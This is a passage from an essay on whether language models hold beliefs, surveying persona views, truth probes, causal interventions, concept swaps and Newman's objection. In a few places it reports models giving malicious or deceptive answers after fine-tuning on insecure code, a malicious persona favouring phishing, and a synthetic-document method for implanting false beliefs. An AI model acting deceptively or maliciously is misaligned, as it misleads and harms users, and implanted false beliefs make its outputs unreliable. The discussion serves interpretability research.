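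A single conversation may contain more than one believer. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is the persona developers train for. On their "instance-persona" view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On their "model-persona" view, it is the set of mechanisms that produce a given persona wherever it appears, so everyone who talks to a particular model's assistant talks to the same mind.

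There is some evidence that personas are more than a way of describing outputs. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers traced this to directions in the activations that shift a model's character in almost any context. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the assistant drifts into claiming to be conscious. They changed only the cached activations at the assistant's own earlier tokens, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. They describe the result as preliminary.

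If we divide a conversation by persona, each new persona inherits the cache, including whatever the previous one had learned. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is a drawback of dividing it that way. They compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and we normally count him as one person throughout.

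For beliefs, the choice of believer should depend on whether the states that represent facts change when the persona does. If the assistant and a malicious persona both rely on the same state about Fincher, there is little reason to say that each has its own belief about him. If that state reverses whenever the persona changes, the persona is the better candidate for the believer.

Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a role-play view, on which a model behaves to some degree like an agent with mental states but has none. There would then be no believer. But an actor who plays a chemist and really synthesises the compound must know some chemistry or get it from someone who does. Similarly, if a model plays an assistant who knows about films and answers questions about them correctly, something has to supply the facts, and we can ask whether that source has beliefs. The sensible default is to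 treat one model running one conversation as the candidate believer, unless there is evidence that its states depend on the persona.

### What the weights store and what a conversation makes active

Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active and standing when it is dormant. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations encode its occurrent beliefs and its weights encode its standing ones. This works well for a fact the model learned in training, such as the capital of France.

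Identifying a model's standing beliefs with its weights works less well for what the model learns during a conversation. A user might mention in her first message that she has already seen *Seven*, and this might not matter until she asks for a recommendation twenty messages later. Until then the information is dormant, like a standing belief, but it is stored in the KV cache rather than the weights. So a model's standing beliefs, if it has any, can consist of stored activations.

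People's active beliefs also tend to become standing ones, whereas nothing a model learns in a conversation changes its weights. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require beliefs to be stable over time for now, partly because philosophers agree much less about how beliefs at different times should fit together than about consistency at a single time. That is reasonable for a model's active beliefs, but it doesn't resolve Helton's doubt about beliefs stored in the weights.

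It is also unclear who or what holds a model's standing beliefs. The film-goer's belong to her alone, but every conversation and persona uses the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin think the weights contain many possible inferences, some of which contradict each other, and that the active persona determines which are available. The weights could then produce both an assistant who is sure it was Fincher and a character who is sure it was Tarantino, and it would be odd to say that the weights believe both. It is better to say that a conversation has a standing belief when the right question would make the belief active there, and to treat the weights as part of what makes this true.

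A state may be active without ever having been standing. A model that reads "37 + 15 = 52" may represent the equation as correct because it has just done the sum. Probes read only activations, so they can't by themselves distinguish what a model had stored from what it has just worked out.

### How to build a truth probe

A researcher who wants to find a model's beliefs about cities might start with a few hundred sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one true or false. She runs each sentence through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where they can carry information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives her 4,096 numbers per sentence. She then fits a classifier that predicts the labels from these numbers alone.

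Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard version:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one sentence and $\mu$ is the average over all the training sentences. The probe multiplies each number in $h - \mu$ by the corresponding weight in $w$ and adds the results, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ so that true sentences get numbers near 1 and false ones near 0. Researchers call the direction of $w$ in activation space a truth direction.

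Imagine a model with only two activations per sentence, and suppose that the average is $\mu = (3, 1)$ and that fitting the probe gives $w = (0.4, 0.8)$. If "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" produces $h = (4, 3)$, then $h - \mu = (1, 2)$. The total is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88. Here are the results for four sentences, of which the probe's training included only the kind without "not":

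| Sentence | Label | $h - \mu$ | Total | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher directed *Fight Club* | True | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Tarantino directed *Fight Club* | False | (−1, −2) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Tarantino did not direct *Fight Club* | True | (1, −2) | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Fincher did not direct *Fight Club* | False | (−1, 2) | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The probe gets the first two right and the last two wrong. In this imaginary model, the first activation tracks whether the sentence is true, and the second tracks whether it contains Fincher's name. Both perfectly predict truth in the training sentences, and the probe relied more on the second because it varied more. A probe with $w = (2, 0)$ would have got all four right, but nothing in the training sentences favoured it.

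The 0.88 is the probe's confidence in its label, not the model's credence, and it would change if the researcher fitted the probe differently.

Researchers therefore test probes on new topics and on negations. They often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that scores every false sentence above every true one gets 0, as ours does on the negated sentences.

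A classifier can find a "truth direction" in a language model because training put that information there, at least for simple sentences, and not because it would find one in any large set of numbers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new sentences about animals, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights.

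### Four conditions on a candidate

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right about things on which the model should have true beliefs. If beliefs help explain why a model answers so many questions correctly, many of those beliefs should be true. The test has to use settled facts, so it can't include sentences about free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins, even though beliefs about unsettled questions are often the ones we most want to know about.

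Coherence covers logical consistency, rewording and combinations of sentences. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should still work on two sentences joined with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that rated both as almost certainly true would fail.

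A probe meets the uniformity condition if the same method works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. If true statements about cities and true statements about arithmetic lay in opposite directions along the same line in the activations, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two methods.

The use condition requires that the model itself draw on the representation to work out what to write, as a believer draws on a belief. Reading activations can test the other three conditions, but not this one.

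A functionalist shouldn't treat all four requirements as part of the definition of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly so that representations meeting them would be useful to researchers, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. If neuroscientists found that people register truths about places and truths about numbers in quite different ways, we wouldn't conclude that people have no beliefs about one of them. In a model, too, several different representations could together play belief's role, though they would be much harder to find.

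Similarly, beliefs don't have to be mostly accurate. Someone who grew up among liars could have mostly false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which would deal with this example, but they decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. Accuracy is therefore useful for finding candidate states, but it's a poor basis for deciding that they are beliefs. Coherence and use are closer to the role itself, because they correspond to the clauses on inference, action and assertion.

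### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes, which are small neural networks, to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. They selected for accuracy alone, and the probes did well on their own datasets. But those datasets contained no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It stayed low even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes therefore hadn't found a representation of truth that also applies to negated sentences.

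Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues (2022) had used coherence, searching for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. They attribute this to the many properties besides truth that also give a statement and its negation opposite scores. For example, "true in the Harry Potter books" is about as coherent as "true".

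Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to using labels, but with simpler probes and cleaner sentences, such as statements about which country a city is in. They found linear truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. But the directions for plain and negated statements about cities still seemed to differ. One hypothesis they considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement but have no unified representation of truth.

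Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for the trouble with negation: they found two directions where others had looked for one. The general direction separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other depends on whether a sentence is negated, so it separates plain sentences correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain sentences will pick up a mixture of the two directions, as the probe in our example did. The remedy is to train on both plain and negated sentences.

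### Whether truth directions generalise

Bao and colleagues suspected that some of the earlier failures were due to the models. They trained probes on plain sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In the two smallest Llama 2 models, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in the larger Llama 2 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the version of that model further trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. These results fit the idea that models represent truth more consistently as they get better at handling language.

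But their standard for success was low. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5, so one barely better than guessing would have passed. They also tested each model at only one layer, and later work suggests that this matters a great deal.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer, mainly in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers. Probes for plain sentences about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated sentences almost exactly the wrong way round, with an AUROC near 0. They began to work on negations only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share.

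Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Bao and colleagues also worked at or next to layer 12 in their 8B models, so those models' failures on two topics may reflect the choice of layer as much as the models' abilities.

These results suggest that an early layer registers something like whether the words go together, and a later one registers whether the sentence as a whole is true. If so, the later state is a much better candidate for belief, and probing the wrong layer could make a model look incoherent when it isn't.

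Poulis and colleagues also found limits that a better choice of layer doesn't remove. Some of their sentences required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and others were sums with up to three operations. For these, truth directions appeared in later layers and were less stable from layer to layer. Probes generalised worse as the number of steps increased. It is unclear how much this counts against belief, because a model that can't do the sum without writing out the steps may have no belief about the answer when it reaches the full stop, just as most people have none when they first read a long sum.

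The wording of the prompt also affects what a probe detects. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct, the truth directions changed, and probes could generalise better to sentences that depended on recalling facts. So a probe applied while the model is only reading a statement may miss a judgement the model would make if asked.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting findings by proposing that a model has truth directions of varying generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one. Probes trained on two different domains can then fail on each other's sentences, even though a probe trained on several domains together finds a direction that works for all of them. If this is right, a probe's failure to transfer between domains is weak evidence that the model lacks a general representation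 of truth, and a general probe's success doesn't show that the model relies on the general direction when a narrower one is available.

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

All these studies tested sentences in isolation or after a short instruction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at what happens later in a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both answers, and fitted a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". In a new conversation, the probe cleanly separated the factual answers from the others.

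They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too. The probe might have been tracking only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on data that included opposite-day examples and required it to label the facts correctly both on opposite day and normally.

Even the sturdier probe became unreliable in longer conversations. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In another, it discusses its own consciousness. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations,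 but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They point out that the reversal also occurred when they replayed a script written by another model. That isn't very strong evidence, since people can change their minds by reading somebody else's argument. A better reason is that when two copies of a language model debated in a script whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A person who reads both parts of a play aloud doesn't change her beliefs at every line, so a state that switches with the speaker looks more like a record of what the current speaker would say than a belief of the model's.

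The two sides of a scripted debate are hardly stable characters that turn up again elsewhere, as Beckmann and Butlin require of a persona, so the instance-persona view can't easily treat them as two believers taking turns. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing a historical figure leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact, while training on harmful examples, which lastingly changes the model's character, affects them more broadly. Lampinen and colleagues likewise saw much weaker effects when the model had only written a science-fiction story. The evidence so far is consistent with a model having fairly stable general beliefs and a few states that depend on its role. But this evidence comes from a few conversations, and the reversals were stronger in the 27B model than in smaller ones, so we can't assume they will disappear as models improve.

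### What a good probe leaves open

A probe that reads the right layer, handles negation, works on new topics and gives stable results through long conversations passes every test so far, but it might still be tracking something other than what the model takes to be true.

A probe meant to detect what a model believes may instead track a property that usually accompanies truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being true and believed by most Westerners, being true and easy to verify online, and being accepted by scientists. Researchers need settled facts to train a probe, and settled facts tend to have all of these properties. Testing the probe on popular misconceptions can be inconclusive, because if it rates one as true, it might be tracking popularity or correctly reporting that the model shares the mistake. Obscure facts that the model demonstrably relies on when it solves problems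 make a more informative test. If the probe rates those as false, it is probably tracking popularity.

The probe may also be detecting a belief that the model attributes to somebody else. In an example from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what Linda and David each believe. A state that marks "David will help" as true for Linda could look very like the model's own belief that David will help. In sentences from an encyclopaedia, what is true and what the writer believes are nearly always the same, so training a probe on them does not teach it to distinguish the two.

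Keeling and Street's worry that a probe for beliefs might be detecting desires instead is now less hypothetical. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the current persona likes a task. Activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the persona is the default assistant, but high for phishing when the persona is malicious. A model whose training rewarded true statements could have a similar preference for them. We could try to tell this preference from belief by testing the probe on truths the model dislikes, where its reading should stay high if it tracks belief and drop if it tracks liking. But this test works only if we already know what the model likes.

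Finally, the model may not use the information that the probe reads. A listener can tell from a computer's fan noise how hard the machine is working, but the noise doesn't affect what the machine does next. Activations could likewise carry information about whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* without that information affecting the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own study. They read the activations after the model had already received the answer, so they had no straightforward way to check what those activations cause. A more accurate probe wouldn't have helped, because the test requires changing the state and seeing whether the model's answers and inferences change with it.

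## Testing by intervention whether a state does the work of belief

Suppose a researcher alters a model's activations so that they represent Tarantino as the director of *Fight Club*. If the altered state is the model's belief, the model should name Tarantino when asked who directed the film, give his birthplace when asked where the film's director was born, and answer unrelated questions, such as those about Burundi, as before.

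### Three ways to change a state

The imaginary model with two activations per sentence shows what intervention adds to probing. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" produced the activations (1, 2), relative to the average, and the probe's output was 0.88. Suppose the model judges a sentence true whenever the first number is positive, and never uses the second. If the researcher changes the second number from 2 to −3, the probe's total becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2 and its output drops to 0.12, but the model still judges the sentence true. If she changes only the first number, from 1 to −1, the probe's output drops only to 0.77, but the model now judges the sentence false. The probe's output depends mostly on a number that the model doesn't use, and the researcher could discover this only by changing the numbers.

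Researchers have three main ways of doing this in real networks. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. For example, they could record activations while the model reads "The birthplace of *Pulp Fiction*'s director is" and paste them into a run on the same sentence about *Fight Club*. If the answer changes from Denver to Knoxville, the pasted activations affect the answer. But those activations might encode the film, the director or the city, since patching copies everything at that point in the network.

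Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ weakens whatever the direction encodes. Removing the direction from the activations altogether is called ablation.

An interchange intervention is a more selective kind of patching that starts from a hypothesis about how the network works. A researcher might propose that the network first finds the film's director and then the director's birthplace. She replaces only the part of the activations that she thinks encodes the director with its value from another input, then works out what her proposed algorithm would output after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop the theory behind such comparisons in *Causal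 Abstraction* and hope it will stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks.

This is close to what Lewis's definition requires. The algorithm corresponds to the psychological theory, and the researcher claims that some state of the network occupies a particular place in it. Each clause of the toy theory then suggests an experiment:

| Clause | Intervention | Result that would support it |
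|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Show the model credits that name Fincher, but hold the candidate state at its earlier value | The model answers as if it hadn't read the credits |
| Inference | Change the state from Fincher to Tarantino | Conclusions that depend on the director change to match, and others stay the same |
| Action | Make the same change in an agent that has to invite the film's director to a festival, then repeat it with a different goal | The agent writes to Tarantino, and with the new goal it does something else that would make sense if he were the director |
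| Assertion | Make the change when the user wants the truth, and again when the prompt tells the model to mislead | The model names Tarantino in the first case and somebody else in the second |
| Revision | Put the state in place, then give the model strong evidence against it | The state weakens, and so do its effects |
| Memory | Change the state early in a conversation, then stop intervening | The change still affects answers many messages later |

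A random change of the same size shouldn't have these effects. If it does, the researcher has probably just disrupted the network.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to make mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

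Li and colleagues also edited the model's activations until the probe decoded a different colour for a chosen square. The model's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the model used the information the probe had decoded.

Those probes were small neural networks, and linear probes did much worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found that linear probes work very well when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player who moves next, instead of "black" or "white". Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the next player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc's colour is $m \times t$, where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ reproduces that product, which explains why linear probes did worse with the colour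 labels. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the researchers could change a disc's owner just by adding a direction to the activations.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* cites this result as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. The choice of concept also affects what we conclude about belief. A disc that stays black for ten moves switches between "mine" and "yours" ten times. Anyone who looked for a stable state meaning "black" might conclude that the network kept losing track of the disc, when it was tracking the disc as "mine" or "yours".

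The Othello experiments support something like the evidence and inference clauses, because moves change the state and the state determines which further moves the network treats as legal. But the network outputs only moves in one game, and the experiments don't test whether it has a state that works like a desire.

### Replacing a step in an inference

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It might have reasoned from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer to a similar sentence.

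They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how those features affected each other. This suggested that the model took both steps and also used some shortcut reasoning. They then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that prompt it to name a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features that had been active for a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

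A memorised link between the sentence and "Austin" can't explain that answer. The model must have some way of getting from a state to its capital, and the replaced features supplied the state. But the example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested such replacements on a larger scale. They took their idea from global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and reasoning, while most of its processing goes on separately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this difference by contrasting a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the brain's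 control of posture, which people don't notice.

To find similar information in a model, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in its activations at one layer affects what it says then or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the final layer for the same token or a later one. Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A direction that strongly resembles the current activations represents something the model is ready to mention if the occasion arises. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and the researchers call this part of the activations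 the J-space.

Swapping two concepts means exchanging how strongly each is present in the model's activations. If the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "6" instead of "8". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

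Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A belief also has to combine with many other beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues tested something like this by replacing "France" with "China" in the model's J-space during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across all the categories they tried, which included animals, months and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and the swap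 failed especially often for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words don't match how it represents them.

### What the swapped states are

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a concept's representation. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for about 6 to 7% of its variation, and a part outside. When the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. They also swapped the unspoken steps in two-step questions. The model's answer changed to match in 61% of trials when they swapped the inside part and in 28% when they swapped the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the change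 from spreading into the J-space. An ordinary probe could therefore read a concept accurately from activations that contribute little to what the model says or concludes.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The researchers found the same pattern in eight passages.

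To judge whether the model believes that the passage is in French, we should consider both the questions on which the swap worked and the continuations on which it didn't. The swapped state meets the assertion and inference clauses, and a psychologist might say that continuing a text is an automatic skill that needn't draw on belief. A bilingual person, for example, can reply in Spanish without thinking about which language it is. But she would normally notice if she called the language French, and the action clause requires belief to guide what one does. It seems fair to treat the swapped state as a near-realiser with a gap in its role.

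A more basic difficulty is that "spider" and "Texas" are concepts, whereas people believe propositions, such as that Dallas is in Texas. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list of active concepts like "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combines them. To find a state that means Fincher directed *Fight Club*, we would want a prompt that mentions two directors and two films, and an edit that changes which director the model assigns to one film without affecting the other.

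A state can pass an intervention test and still be an attitude other than belief. In one example, the model had to choose between A and B after learning that its last choice had made it happy or sad. The J-space contained words like "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed the choice. That state guides action, but it is more like an intention than a belief.

None of this depends on whether the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience, and they note that the network lacks the recurrent loops through which the brain's workspace is thought to broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison with the brain from the standpoint of neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

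### Implanting a false belief

The edits described so far last for a single piece of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead changed what a model had apparently learned, then tested how deeply it believed the new claim. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. These included the claims that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

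They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, changes particular weights associated with a fact. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes articles, textbooks and papers that take the claim for granted, and they train the model on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested generality with tasks that never mentioned the claim. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Prompting and the synthetic documents both affected the answers, though the most absurd claims had less influence on practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It sometimes implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, which isn't how a belief behaves.

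They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

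Robustness doesn't obviously count in favour of belief, because a state that survived every argument would fit the revision clause worse than one that sometimes changed in response. A model that has read 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F may reasonably trust them over one opponent in a debate. But the experiment would be more informative if it varied the strength of the evidence and checked whether the model's confidence changed accordingly.

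Slocum and colleagues also applied standard truth probes to the models' internal states. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the claims had been implanted by prompting or by synthetic documents. Yet the prompted models often abandoned those claims under pressure. The probes had apparently detected a state that governs what a model says in the present context, which may not be what it would maintain if challenged.

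In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes to find any direction that could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

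These experiments test memory, action and inference together, which the J-space swaps don't. But fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the experiments show that some change produces these effects, not which state is responsible.

### Newman's objection and the rock that runs a program

Suppose an interchange intervention shows that some state of a network has exactly the role the theory describes. According to an old argument, such a result could be far too easy to get.

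In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. A theory might claim only that some relation links a first thing to a second, and the second to a third. This theory is true of a teapot, a sock and the planet Mars, because the pairs (teapot, sock) and (sock, Mars) form such a relation. It is true of any three things for the same reason, so we learn from it only that there are at least three things.

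The Ramsey sentence for belief is a stronger claim than this, because O-terms like "sign" and "sentence" keep their meanings. But it still contains the clause "there are two states such that", and if any collection of physical conditions can count as a state, we can choose collections that fit the description.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that by this standard any ordinary object runs any simple program. A program might have two states, N for having no opinion about *Fight Club* and F for believing that Fincher directed it, and go through N, F, F, N in four minutes. In that time, a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical conditions, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we define N as "$r_1$ or $r_4$" and F as "$r_2$ or $r_3$", the rock runs the program. John Searle similarly argued that by this standard the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early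 word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

The natural reply is that the rock would have entered $r_2$ whether or not anyone had shown it the credits. Chalmers gave Putnam a similar answer in the 1990s, arguing that a system implements a program only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs. Interventions test whether a system meets this condition, so one might expect them to avoid the problem.

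### When the mapping does all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that they aren't, if researchers can use any mapping they like between the network's states and the algorithm's. A tiny network illustrates the problem. It answers four questions by giving each one a number and looking up the answer, and it has no separate state for the director:

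| Question | Network's number | Answer | Mapping A | Mapping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of *Fight Club*'s director | 1 | Denver | Fincher, birthplace | red, *Fight Club* |
| First feature by *Fight Club*'s director | 2 | *Alien 3* | Fincher, first feature | blue, *Fight Club* |
| Birthplace of *Pulp Fiction*'s director | 3 | Knoxville | Tarantino, birthplace | blue, *Pulp Fiction* |
| First feature by *Pulp Fiction*'s director | 4 | *Reservoir Dogs* | Tarantino, first feature | red, *Pulp Fiction* |

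Under mapping A, the network finds the director and then answers the question about him. To test this, we run the first question and swap in the director from the fourth. The mapping gives "Tarantino, birthplace", which translates back into the number 3, and the network outputs "Knoxville", as the algorithm predicts. The network's output matches the algorithm's for all sixteen combinations of questions, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

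Under mapping B, the network sorts the questions into two meaningless groups, red and blue, and then uses the group and the film to find the answer. If we run the first question with the group from the third, we get "blue, *Fight Club*", which is number 2, and the network outputs *Alien 3*. That also matches the algorithm, and so do the other fifteen combinations. We can't tell from this test which algorithm the network follows, because the mappings contain the information about how the questions are related.

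Sutter and colleagues prove a general result of this sort. Assume that the inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Then a perfect mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for that task. (They compare this to extreme overfitting, because the mapping can draw on perfect information about the network.)

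They also trained such mappings. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm first worked out the order of the names and then chose one. With a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they had learned nothing. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also matched it, but less accurately.

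### Four ways to limit the mapping

Counterfactual requirements exclude Putnam's rock but not the tiny network, which gives the right output after every swap. We also need to restrict the mapping.

One option is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, and to fix them before testing. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, linear mappings improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. This result gives some support to the restriction, but a simple mapping may not pick out what the network uses. Some networks seem to encode information non-linearly, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have supplied part of the solution. The Othello case shows that choosing the right concepts can make a complicated mapping simple.

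Researchers can also test the mapping on inputs that weren't used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on new names, it failed. In our example, we could add questions about *Seven*. If the network had a general state for the director, a mapping fitted to the other two films should identify Fincher again. With the lookup table, somebody would have to add the new entries by hand. This is probably the most useful single check, but the new inputs have to be different enough, because the flexible mappings did well on new sentences that used familiar names.

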